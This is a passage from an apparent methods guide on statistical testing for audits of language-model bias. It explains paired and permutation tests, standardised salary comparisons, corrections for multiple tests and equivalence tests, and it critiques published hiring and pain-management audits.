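Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear racial gap in shortlisting when they tested five newer models. Applications with Black names were shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, or about one decision out of 600 per race. The confidence interval ran from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. Matching made this estimate far more precise than an unpaired analysis, which would have had a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The result doesn't contradict the one from 24,024 pairs, because a name can only change a borderline decision, and the audit's twelve job profiles may have produced few of those.

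Four pairs share each job posting, so Gao and colleagues treated the average difference for each posting as one observation. Separately, they resampled whole postings 2,000 times to get confidence intervals. They did not do the same for names.

How much this matters depends on how much callback rates vary among names of the same race. If the lists held 40 names per race, Gemma's gap would stop being significant once individual names' callback rates typically differed from their group's average by about 1.5 percentage points. Differences that large would have to account for at least three-quarters of the decisions that Gemma changed. That seems unlikely, but it can't be checked because the audit doesn't report results by name.

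### The signed-rank test for ratings

For each résumé, the auditor can subtract one name's rating from the other's. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* then uses the direction and relative size of these differences.

Suppose a model rates each of twelve résumés twice, once under the name Emily and once under Jacob. Emily's rating is one point higher on six résumés, two points lower on one, and equal to Jacob's on five. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the five equal pairs and ranks the other seven differences by size, ignoring their signs. The six one-point differences tie for ranks 1 to 6, so each gets the average, 3.5. The two-point difference gets rank 7.

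The ranks in Emily's favour add up to 6 × 3.5 = 21, and those in Jacob's favour to 7. If the names were interchangeable, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign. Of the 128 possible combinations of signs, 46 give a result at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 0.36. With many pairs, software uses a normal approximation instead. Without ties, it is

$$z = \frac{W^+ - m(m+1)/4}{\sqrt{m(m+1)(2m+1)/24}},$$

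where $W^+$ is the sum of the ranks in favour of one group and $m$ is the number of unequal pairs.

Wilcoxon's advice to drop equal pairs is still the default in most software, but the statistician John Pratt proposed keeping them in the ranking. A University of Minnesota course page explains that zero is smaller than any other difference and so belongs at the bottom. In the example, the equal pairs take ranks 1 to 5, each one-point difference gets rank 8.5 and the two-point difference gets rank 12. The p-value then falls from 0.36 to 0.125 because the two-point difference carries less weight relative to the one-point differences. *On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared the two methods and found that each is better in some situations.

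Language models often give a résumé the same rating under both names. If the ratings in every unequal pair differ by one point, all the ranks are equal, and the signed-rank test reduces to counting which name received the higher rating more often, as McNemar's test does.

Dropping equal pairs also affects the effect size. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, describes a paired version of the probability of superiority, with ties left out or counted as half, and passes on the advice to report both. Emily is favored in 6 of 7 unequal pairs, or 86 percent, but the figure is 71 percent when ties count as half. In Gemma's hiring decisions, the Black name is favored in 65 percent of the pairs with different decisions, but the figure falls to 50.3 percent when ties count as half. The first figure describes the direction of the changes, and the second also reflects how rare they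 were.

One of the signed-rank test's two assumptions about the differences is that their sizes are comparable. Peres warns that this is often unrealistic for a scale from 1 to 10, because the test treats a move from 4 to 5 as equal to a move from 8 to 9. The rank-sum test doesn't need this assumption.

The signed-rank test also assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero if the null hypothesis is true. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, simulated lopsided differences whose true mean was zero. The signed-rank test rejected in 12 percent of samples with 50 pairs, 63 percent with 500 and all of them with 5,000. The paired t-test rejected in 5 to 6 percent. Urbano concludes that researchers should stop using the signed-rank test to compare search engines, because the differences in those comparisons are often lopsided.

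The objection is weaker in a bias audit, where the null hypothesis is usually that the name makes no difference. If that is true, swapping Emily and Jacob changes nothing, so the differences must be symmetric. Suppose a model gives Emily one point more on 80 percent of résumés and four points less on the rest. The average gap is zero, but the model treats the names differently, so rejecting the null hypothesis is correct. The rejection doesn't show that the model rates Emily higher on average. For claims about the average, Urbano's results support using the paired t-test.

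### Standardised salaries

Hiring decisions and ratings use the same scale for every résumé, but salaries don't. Suppose average offers have a standard deviation of 50,000 dollars across résumés, and offers for the same résumé have a standard deviation of 5,000. A pay gap of 1,000 dollars is then a fifth of the standard deviation for one résumé, but only about a fiftieth of the standard deviation of the pooled offers. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions would be about 8 percentage points for a single résumé and less than 1 for the pooled offers. With 3,000 offers per gender, that gap must be about 3.5 points to be significant at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

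Gerszberg and colleagues compared standardised offers, $(C-A_r)/\sigma_r$, where $C$ is the offer, $A_r$ is the average offer for résumé $r$, and $\sigma_r$ is the typical spread of its offers within each gender. Subtracting $A_r$ removes the differences between résumés, which is the main purpose of pairing. The spread within each gender is a good choice of scale because a pay gap between the genders doesn't inflate it.

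The drawback of dividing by $\sigma_r$ is that a dollar then counts for more on some résumés than on others. In a hypothetical audit of two résumés, this reverses the result.

| Résumé | Pay gap | Spread $\sigma_r$ | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | $10,000 in men's favour | $40,000 | 0.25 in men's favour |
| Trainee | $1,000 in women's favour | $2,000 | 0.50 in women's favour |
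| Average | $4,500 in men's favour | | 0.125 in women's favour |

Neither average is wrong, but they answer different questions, and only the one in dollars describes the money that women lose.

Round figures can also distort the scale. If a model offers 90,000 dollars under 49 names and 95,000 under one woman's name, $\sigma_r$ is only about 700 dollars, and the higher offer is nearly seven times $\sigma_r$ above the average. If all 50 offers are the same, $\sigma_r$ is zero and the formula fails. When the test uses pronouns, $A_r$ and $\sigma_r$ include the offers to "they/them" candidates, so those offers can affect a comparison between women and men.

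Standardising also leaves differences in shape between résumés. One résumé's offers might form a bell curve while another's cluster at two round figures. Liu (2018), in *A Kolmogorov-Smirnov type test for two inter-dependent random variables*, shows that a one-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can handle observations with different distributions if the researcher knows each distribution. The researcher puts all the values on the same scale from 0 to 1 by replacing each with the share of its own distribution at or below it. An auditor can only estimate each résumé's distribution from its 50 offers. Since both genders share the same résumés, the remaining differences in shape don't create a false pay gap, but they can make the standard p-value somewhat too large.

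### Differences and shuffles within a résumé

The auditor can avoid standardising by testing the differences in dollars. For each résumé, the auditor subtracts the average offer to men from the average offer to women, then applies a paired t-test to the 120 differences. In the earlier invented model, single answers to a prompt vary by 5,000 dollars and the pay gap varies by 1,000 dollars between résumés. With 25 names per gender, the standard error of the average gap is 158 dollars, ignoring differences between names. If average offers vary by 50,000 dollars between résumés, the standard error in an unpaired test on all 6,000 offers would be about 1,300 dollars.

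Offers to executives can still dominate an average gap in dollars. Taking the logarithm of every offer before comparing pairs gives an average percentage gap, so a 2 percent cut counts equally for a trainee and an executive. Reporting both averages would show whether the gap is concentrated in highly paid jobs.

To compare whole distributions, the auditor can shuffle the gender labels within each résumé. The 50 offers for one résumé stay together, and the software randomly labels 25 of them as women's. It does this separately for all 120 résumés each time before it recalculates $D$. This permutation test handles ties and allows for differences in shape between résumés. If the auditor uses standardised offers, the software has to recalculate $\sigma_r$ after every shuffle, because $\sigma_r$ depends on the labels.

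Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used this approach in a medical audit. They described the same patients to 17 models under four races and two sexes, and compared each version with the one describing a White man. Where the provider allowed it, they gave both versions in a comparison the same random seed to cancel some of the sampling noise. They averaged the differences for each case, then randomly flipped the signs of these averages to see how often chance would produce an equally large gap.

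Young and Matthews's first set had only six cases, which gives 64 combinations of signs, so no p-value could fall below 2/64, or 0.031. Their conclusions therefore rest mainly on a second set of 50 cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies was significant after correction for the number of tests. They also tested whether unusable answers depended on the patient's identity. They shuffled the failures among the eight versions of a case with the same seed, so a case that failed under every identity couldn't count as evidence of bias.

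### Pronouns and gendered names

Comparing answers within each résumé removes differences between résumés but not differences between names. In the running example, Emily appears only among the women's names, so a preference for that name still counts towards the women's average on all 120 résumés.

An unpaired test then makes two errors in opposite directions. Let $\rho_N$ be the share of the variance that lies between names of the same gender, $\rho_R$ the share between résumés, and $m$ the number of résumés per name. If the gender gap is the same for every résumé, the true variance of the average gap is

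$$1 + (m-1)\rho_N - \rho_R$$

times what the unpaired test assumes. With 120 résumés, $\rho_R = 0.5$ and $\rho_N = 0.02$, the factor is 2.88, so the p-values are too small. The errors would cancel at a $\rho_N$ of about 0.004.

Shuffling labels separately within each résumé doesn't solve this, because Emily could then count as a woman on one résumé and a man on the next. For gendered names, the auditor should shuffle the labels across names, as in the earlier remedy for clustering, so that each name keeps the same label on every résumé. This also preserves the matching, since every name appears on every résumé.

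In the pronoun set, every name appears in all three groups, so each answer has a partner in each other group with the same name and résumé. This gives 3,000 matched pairs for any two pronouns. Answers for gendered names have no such partner. If a signed-rank test paired Emily with Jacob because both come first in their lists, reordering the lists could change the result. In the invented salary model, using the same names for both genders reduces the standard error from $253 to $158.

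*Cochran's Q test* extends McNemar's test to all three pronouns at once, and the *Friedman test* compares ratings across all three within each matched set. Like the chi-square test for three groups, neither test identifies which pronoun the model favours.

Gerszberg and colleagues used an ordinary chi-square test for hiring decisions, which treats matched answers as independent, so their pronoun p-values are probably too large for the names and résumés they tested. GPT-4's p-value with the plain wording was 0.0515, and a correlation of little more than 0.01 between matched answers would bring it below the usual threshold of 0.05. At a correlation of one third, it would be between 0.01 and 0.02, whether the published figure compares two pronouns or all three.

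Pronouns give the cleaner comparison, but they state gender explicitly, and a model may respond to that differently than to a name. Young and Matthews raised this concern about explicit labels for race and sex, and tested both names and labels. Gerszberg and colleagues also ran both versions, which is the safer design when an employer's real applications will mostly contain names without pronouns.

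## Significance, size of difference and many tests at once

Even a p-value that accounts for clustering and pairing depends on both the size of the gap and the number of queries. In most fields, the cost of collecting data limits the sample size, but someone auditing a language model can often get ten times as many answers for a small sum.

### How the p-value depends on the number of queries

For two groups of $n$ answers each, the chi-square statistic for hiring decisions is

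$$\chi^2 = \frac{n\,d^2}{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)},$$

where $d$ is the gap between the hiring rates and $\bar p$ is the pooled rate. The model determines the gap and the pooled rate, but the auditor chooses $n$. The table shows what happens when a model hires 50 percent of women and 47 percent of men, if all answers are independent.

| Answers per group | Chi-square | p-value | Gap in points, with 95% interval |
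|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 3.0 (−5.0 to 11.0) |
| 3,000 | 5.4 | 0.02 | 3.0 (0.5 to 5.5) |
| 30,000 | 54 | $2\times10^{-13}$ | 3.0 (2.2 to 3.8) |

The model is equally biased in all three rows. With about 77,000 answers per group, even a gap of half a point would be significant. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, warns that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. The interval is more useful than the p-value because extra data narrow it around the size of the gap.

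### A bias score made of p-values

Gerszberg and colleagues wanted a single number for comparing prompts, so they built one from p-values. For $n$ groups, with $P_{ij}$ as the p-value for groups $i$ and $j$, their score is

$$b = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}(1-P_{ij}).$$

The score relies on the misreading described earlier, that a p-value is the probability that both samples come from the same distribution. Calculating a p-value requires assuming that they do, so the result can't also be the probability that they do. The mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret these statistics and found widespread errors, even among people with advanced training.

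If the null hypothesis is true and the test's assumptions hold, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Gerszberg and colleagues also mistakenly expect an unbiased model to produce a p-value of 1. The p-value for such a model is below 0.05 in 5 percent of audits and below 0.5 in half of them, and $1-p$ averages 0.5. Two audits of the same unbiased model would typically differ in $1-p$ by about 0.33.

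Not every valid p-value follows this pattern exactly. *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Null Hypotheses* notes that some, such as those from Fisher's exact test, fall below a given threshold less often than they nominally should. Dependence between answers also changes the average of $1-p$. With the design effect of 3.38 from the earlier example, it would be about 0.68 for an unbiased model. If the only dependence were a correlation of one third between matched answers, it would be about 0.44.

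An auditor can check for this by repeatedly splitting the women's names into two random halves and comparing them. If the p-values pile up near zero, the test is treating dependent answers as independent. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* discusses a similar proposal in medicine, which is to judge whether a trial assigned its patients fairly from the distribution of p-values for their initial characteristics.

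The printed formula also has a smaller error. The sum counts each pair of groups twice, for example women against men and men against women, but the fraction in front divides by the number of distinct pairs. The result is therefore twice the average of $1-p$, with a maximum of 2. This doesn't affect which prompt looks better, because every score is doubled.

### What the score does to the ranking of prompts

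The team counted a debiasing prompt as successful if its score was even slightly lower than the plain prompt's. For the model labelled Llama 2 70B, with gendered names, $D$ (the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of pay) was 253 answers in 3,000 with the plain prompt, 243 with the DEI statement, and 254 with the statement plus a request for a reason. By the team's rule, the statement alone succeeded and the combination failed, although all three scores agree to eight decimal places.

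A prompt with no effect would lower the score in about half of the comparisons. The published p-values imply that the DEI statement lowered it in 10 of 13 comparisons for pay, but 13 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 9 percent of the time. For hiring, the statement lowered the score in only 2 of 13 comparisons. The hiring p-values themselves, several of which became extremely small, are better evidence than that count.

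The average over three pronoun pairs can also be misleading. For Llama 2 70B's pay offers, the DEI statement lowered the average of $1-p$ from 0.99 to 0.71. Almost all of this drop came from the pair with the smallest gap, women and non-binary candidates, whose p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.87. The gap between men and non-binary candidates widened from 8.7 to 10.2 percentage points, but this hardly affected the average because $1-p$ for that pair was already almost 1.

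The best defence of the score is that nearly every comparison used 3,000 answers per group. At a fixed sample size, a larger $D$ for pay always means a smaller p-value, so the score ranks prompts in the same order as $D$ for any single pair of groups. A second defence is that some statisticians accept $1-p$ as a measure of the evidence against all the assumptions behind the test, including the null hypothesis, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) note in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

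This defence is weaker for hiring. A gap of 3 percentage points gives a p-value of 0.02 when the model hires about half of the candidates, but 0.0001 when it hires 90 percent. Asking for a reason made the models up to 40 percent less likely to hire. A prompt could therefore raise the p-value, and so appear to reduce bias, without changing the gap. Even for pay, the score ranks prompts but does not show whether the differences between them are larger than expected by chance.

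To find out whether a prompt changed the gap, the auditor has to test the change itself. Suppose the gap is 3 points with the plain prompt and 2 points with a new one, with 3,000 independent answers per group each time. The change is 1 point with a standard error of about 1.8, which gives a p-value of 0.58, so there is practically no evidence that the new prompt had an effect. This is true even though the gap is significant at the 0.05 level with the plain prompt (p = 0.02) and not with the new one (p = 0.12).

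Effects of different sizes can also have the same p-value. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, one experiment finds a difference of 3 with a standard error of 1, and another finds a difference of 12 with a standard error of 4. Both have a p-value of 0.003, although the second effect is four times the first, and a direct comparison of the two gives a p-value of 0.03.

### An effect size for each kind of answer

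The table gives a suitable effect size for each kind of output, with examples based on invented audits from earlier sections.

| Output | Effect size | Example with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Difference in rates, with the ratio beside it | 3.0 points (0.5 to 5.5); ratio 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) |
| Rating | Probability of superiority | 0.55 (0.51 to 0.58) |
| Salary | Difference in mean offers | $1,500 (488 to 2,512) |

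The rating example has 500 answers per group, and the other two have 3,000. The interval for the rating example uses the Brunner-Munzel standard error. In a real audit, the standard errors should allow for answers that share a name or résumé.

An auditor who reports $D$ for salaries should also report its margin of error. With 3,000 independent answers per group, random variation moves the gap between the two curves by up to about 3.5 percentage points in 95 percent of audits. An observed $D$ of 8.4 points is then compatible with a true largest gap of roughly 5 to 12 points.

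A hiring audit could give readers everything they need in one sentence: "The model hired 50 percent of women and 47 percent of men, a gap of 3.0 points (95 percent interval 0.5 to 5.5, 3,000 answers per group, p = 0.02)." The sentence gives the gap's direction, size and uncertainty, and the p-value adds little to these.

### Correcting for 268 tests

The appendix to the running example contains 268 p-values, 52 for hiring and 108 each for ratings and pay. If every null hypothesis were true and every test accurate, about 13 would fall below 0.05 by chance. The actual number is 142, so chance alone can't explain the overall pattern, but the count doesn't identify which of the 142 reflect real differences.

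An auditor can control two kinds of error rate. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called a family. If all the null hypotheses are true, it is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$ for $m$ independent tests at threshold $\alpha$, or 84 percent for 36 tests at 0.05. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false positives among the results declared significant.

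The *Bonferroni correction* controls the family-wise rate by comparing every p-value with $\alpha/m$. The *Holm correction* controls the same rate but compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next smallest with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini-Hochberg correction* controls the false discovery rate. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $k\alpha/m$, finds the largest $k$ that passes, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

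The table shows all three applied to the seven p-values from comparing ratings of "he/him" and "they/them" candidates with the plain wording. Bold thresholds mark the results that remain significant.

| Model | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.000004 | **0.0071** | **0.0071** | **0.0071** |
| GPT-4 | 0.0039 | **0.0071** | **0.0083** | **0.0143** |
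| Mistral 7B | 0.0082 | 0.0071 | **0.0100** | **0.0214** |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0178 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | **0.0286** |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0232 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | **0.0357** |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0397 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | **0.0429** |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.65 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Of the 268 p-values, 65 remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, 68 after Holm and 119 after Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm never finds fewer results than Bonferroni and gives the same guarantee, so it is the better choice for claims about individual models. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search for problems, where an auditor can tolerate about 5 percent false alarms among the flagged results. Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests are related. The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, which an auditor can't assume when the same answers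 appear in several comparisons.

None of these corrections can fix a p-value that was wrong to begin with. For pay with gendered names and the plain wording, Llama 2 7B's p-value is 0.00015, and the result stays significant even after a Bonferroni correction across all 268 tests. But if answers about the same name had a correlation of 0.02, the p-value would be closer to 0.12.

The auditor also has to decide which tests to correct together as a family. Mistral's p-value of 0.0082 remains significant after Holm correction in a family of seven tests but not in a family of 268. In Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment, no differences remained significant after correction across the whole of their larger study, but a few, all favouring Black patients, did when they corrected within a single model. A sensible family includes every test that could have supported the headline claim. The auditor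 should define the family before seeing any results and publish every p-value. Gerszberg and colleagues didn't correct their p-values but printed them all, so readers can apply a correction themselves.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. To keep 80 percent power under Bonferroni, an auditor needs about 2.1 times as many independent answers for 36 tests as for one, and about 2.7 times as many for 268. This is feasible if the auditor can add names and résumés. A strong effect will remain significant after correction anyway. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. After correction, founders from elite universities still received significantly more in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and business pitch.

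### Why a non-significant result does not show fairness

A non-significant result can mean that the model treats both groups alike, or that the audit was too small or too noisy to detect a difference. An *equivalence test* can distinguish between the two. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, both recommend the version known as two one-sided tests. The auditor first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest gap that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out gaps that large in either direction. With an observed gap $\hat d$ and standard error $SE$, both of these must hold at the 5 percent level:

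$$\frac{\hat d+\delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\delta-\hat d}{SE} > 1.645.$$

This is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. In the following example, a model that hires about half of all candidates shows a gap of 0.5 points, and the auditor has set the margin at 2 points.

| Answers per group | p-value for a difference | 90% interval in points | Conclusion |
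|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.70 | −1.6 to 2.6 | unresolved |
| 30,000 | 0.22 | −0.2 to 1.2 | equivalent within 2 points |
| 300,000 | 0.0001 | 0.3 to 0.7 | a real gap, but within 2 points |

In an ordinary significance test, the least informative audits tend to produce the largest p-values, and adding queries makes a fair model more likely to fail because of a trivial difference. An equivalence test avoids this because additional queries help a fair model pass.

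Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm that statistics can't settle. Tomek and colleagues argue that this subjectivity is acceptable if researchers state and justify their choice. They cite drug regulators, who treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Those bounds, like the four-fifths rule, would be far too lenient for a hiring audit with identical résumés.

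If there is no agreed margin, the auditor can report the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of whether language models can report on their own computation. The study had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even trivial effects would have been significant. In the example with 30,000 answers per group, the smallest supported margin is 1.2 points.

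An auditor can also state a *detection limit*, the smallest true gap that the audit would detect 80 percent of the time. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.6 percentage points for hiring rates near 50 percent with 3,000 independent answers per group. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies bias in models' internal representations, advises auditors to calculate the limit in advance and to describe a null result below it as underpowered.

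Detection limits are more useful for planning an audit than for interpreting it. Greenland and colleagues warn that a non-significant result doesn't favour "no effect" over a particular effect, even if the test had 90 percent power to detect that effect. Suppose the observed gap is 1.9 standard errors, so that p = 0.057. The test would have 90 percent power to detect a true gap of 3.24 standard errors, but the observed gap is closer to 3.24 than to zero. You can see this from the confidence interval but not from the power figure.

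In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, how large a difference could be ruled out depended on the outcome. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinician-written cases were within a quarter of a point. But for decisions about prescribing strong opioids, the first of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. "No significant bias" would be a correct summary of both results, but it would be dangerous for the opioid decisions because it would hide the possibility of a large difference.

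### Thirty-six contrasts and no survivors

Vohra and Ravikiran used most of these methods to check a finding from Lukk (2026). *FairFund-Bench* gave 14 models requests for financial aid from people with different names. When the models rated one request at a time, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White applicants on a five-point scale. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian applicants placed 0.067 positions lower than White applicants. If this reversal were general, it could explain why some audits find bias in favour of minorities and others find bias against them.

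Vohra and Ravikiran tested for racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. For each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's, making 36 contrasts in total. None was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

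In two of the rating results, Black names scored higher than White names, by 0.047 points in hiring (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.0025. That is too large to pass by itself among 36 tests, where the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014, but it would have passed in a family limited to the twelve rating contrasts, where the threshold would have been 0.0042. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage in these results.

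The main analysis tested whether the hiring gap between Black and White names changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which includes a reversal as large as Lukk's. The evidence against the reversal therefore comes from equivalence tests that use Lukk's published effects as the margins.

| Outcome, Black against White names | Standard error | Could the data exclude an effect of the published size? |
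|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.023 points | yes, narrowly: bound of 0.084 against a margin of 0.090 |
| Rating, lending | 0.015 points | yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.009 points | yes |
| Ranking, hiring, original data | 0.090 positions | no: bound of 0.174 against a margin of 0.067 |
| Ranking, hiring, with 12,000 more ranked candidates | 0.027 positions | yes: bound of 0.052 |
| Ranking, lending | 0.047 positions | no |
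| Ranking, triage | 0.083 positions | no |

For ranking in lending and triage, no result could have excluded the published effect. Even if the observed gap had been zero, the bound would have been 1.645 standard errors, which is 0.077 positions in lending and 0.137 in triage. Both are larger than the margin of 0.067.

The exclusions have limits too. A bound of 0.084 rules out an advantage of 0.090 rating points but not one of 0.08. Lukk's interval for that effect was 0.05 to 0.14, so the hiring data are compatible with much of that range. Vohra and Ravikiran also commissioned the extra ranking data after seeing that the original result was inconclusive. They disclosed this and kept the new data out of the 36 contrasts, but the exclusion would be stronger if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

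They also tested their analysis with *planted disparities*, artificial gaps of known size added to the triage rankings. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. This check is useful because a bug that scrambled the group labels would have made every planted gap disappear. However, it can't show whether the names had any effect on the models, and it was least reliable for gaps of about the size in dispute.

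Some of the ranking prompts could not have revealed a preference. When four applications differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of applications that also differed in quality. An auditor who used only near-identical applications would have found equal rankings and might have mistaken them for fairness.

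The order of the applications may matter as much as the names. Candidates listed first ranked 0.094 standard deviations higher, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. But the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so it is unclear which is larger.

### Permutation tests that report a distance

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose a test that produces both an effect size and a p-value. It works on free text, such as medical advice, which none of the three standard tests can handle directly.

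The auditor collects $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to a changed one. Software converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates how similar the original answers are to one another, which captures the model's ordinary variation, and how similar they are to the answers to the changed prompt. The effect size is the distance between these two distributions of similarity. Rauba and colleagues measure this distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum.

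To get the p-value, the software shuffles all $2k$ answers between the two prompts $B$ times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. If $c$ shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one,

$$p = \frac{1+c}{1+B}.$$

Adding 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so the p-value is never zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* gives the conditions under which this formula is exact.

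In one case study, the team added instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a healthcare question. The distance for GPT-4's answers was 0.22 with the doctor instruction, which was not significant, and 0.32 with the comedian instruction, with a p-value below 0.001. The distance needs a p-value beside it because, like $D$, it is above zero even when only chance is at work. A distance of 0.22 therefore doesn't by itself show that the doctor instruction had an effect.

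The distance also depends heavily on the embedding model used to measure meaning. For the doctor instruction, one embedding model gave a distance of 0.21 that was not significant, and another gave 0.07 with a p-value below 0.001. Distances are therefore comparable only within a single set-up. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction as the default for many comparisons, but the table for this case study marks significance without it. Of its 72 results for eight roles and nine models, 18 are significant at 0.05, and at most two would remain significant after the correction.

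For salaries, an auditor can keep the procedure but choose a distance with a clear meaning, such as the *Wasserstein distance*, one of the alternatives that Rauba and colleagues tried. It is the area between the two cumulative distributions. For pay, it equals the average number of dollars that offers would have to move to make the distributions identical. The distance is 1,000 dollars for the earlier model that cuts 2 percent of women's offers by 50,000 dollars. With gendered names, the auditor should again shuffle whole names rather than single answers.
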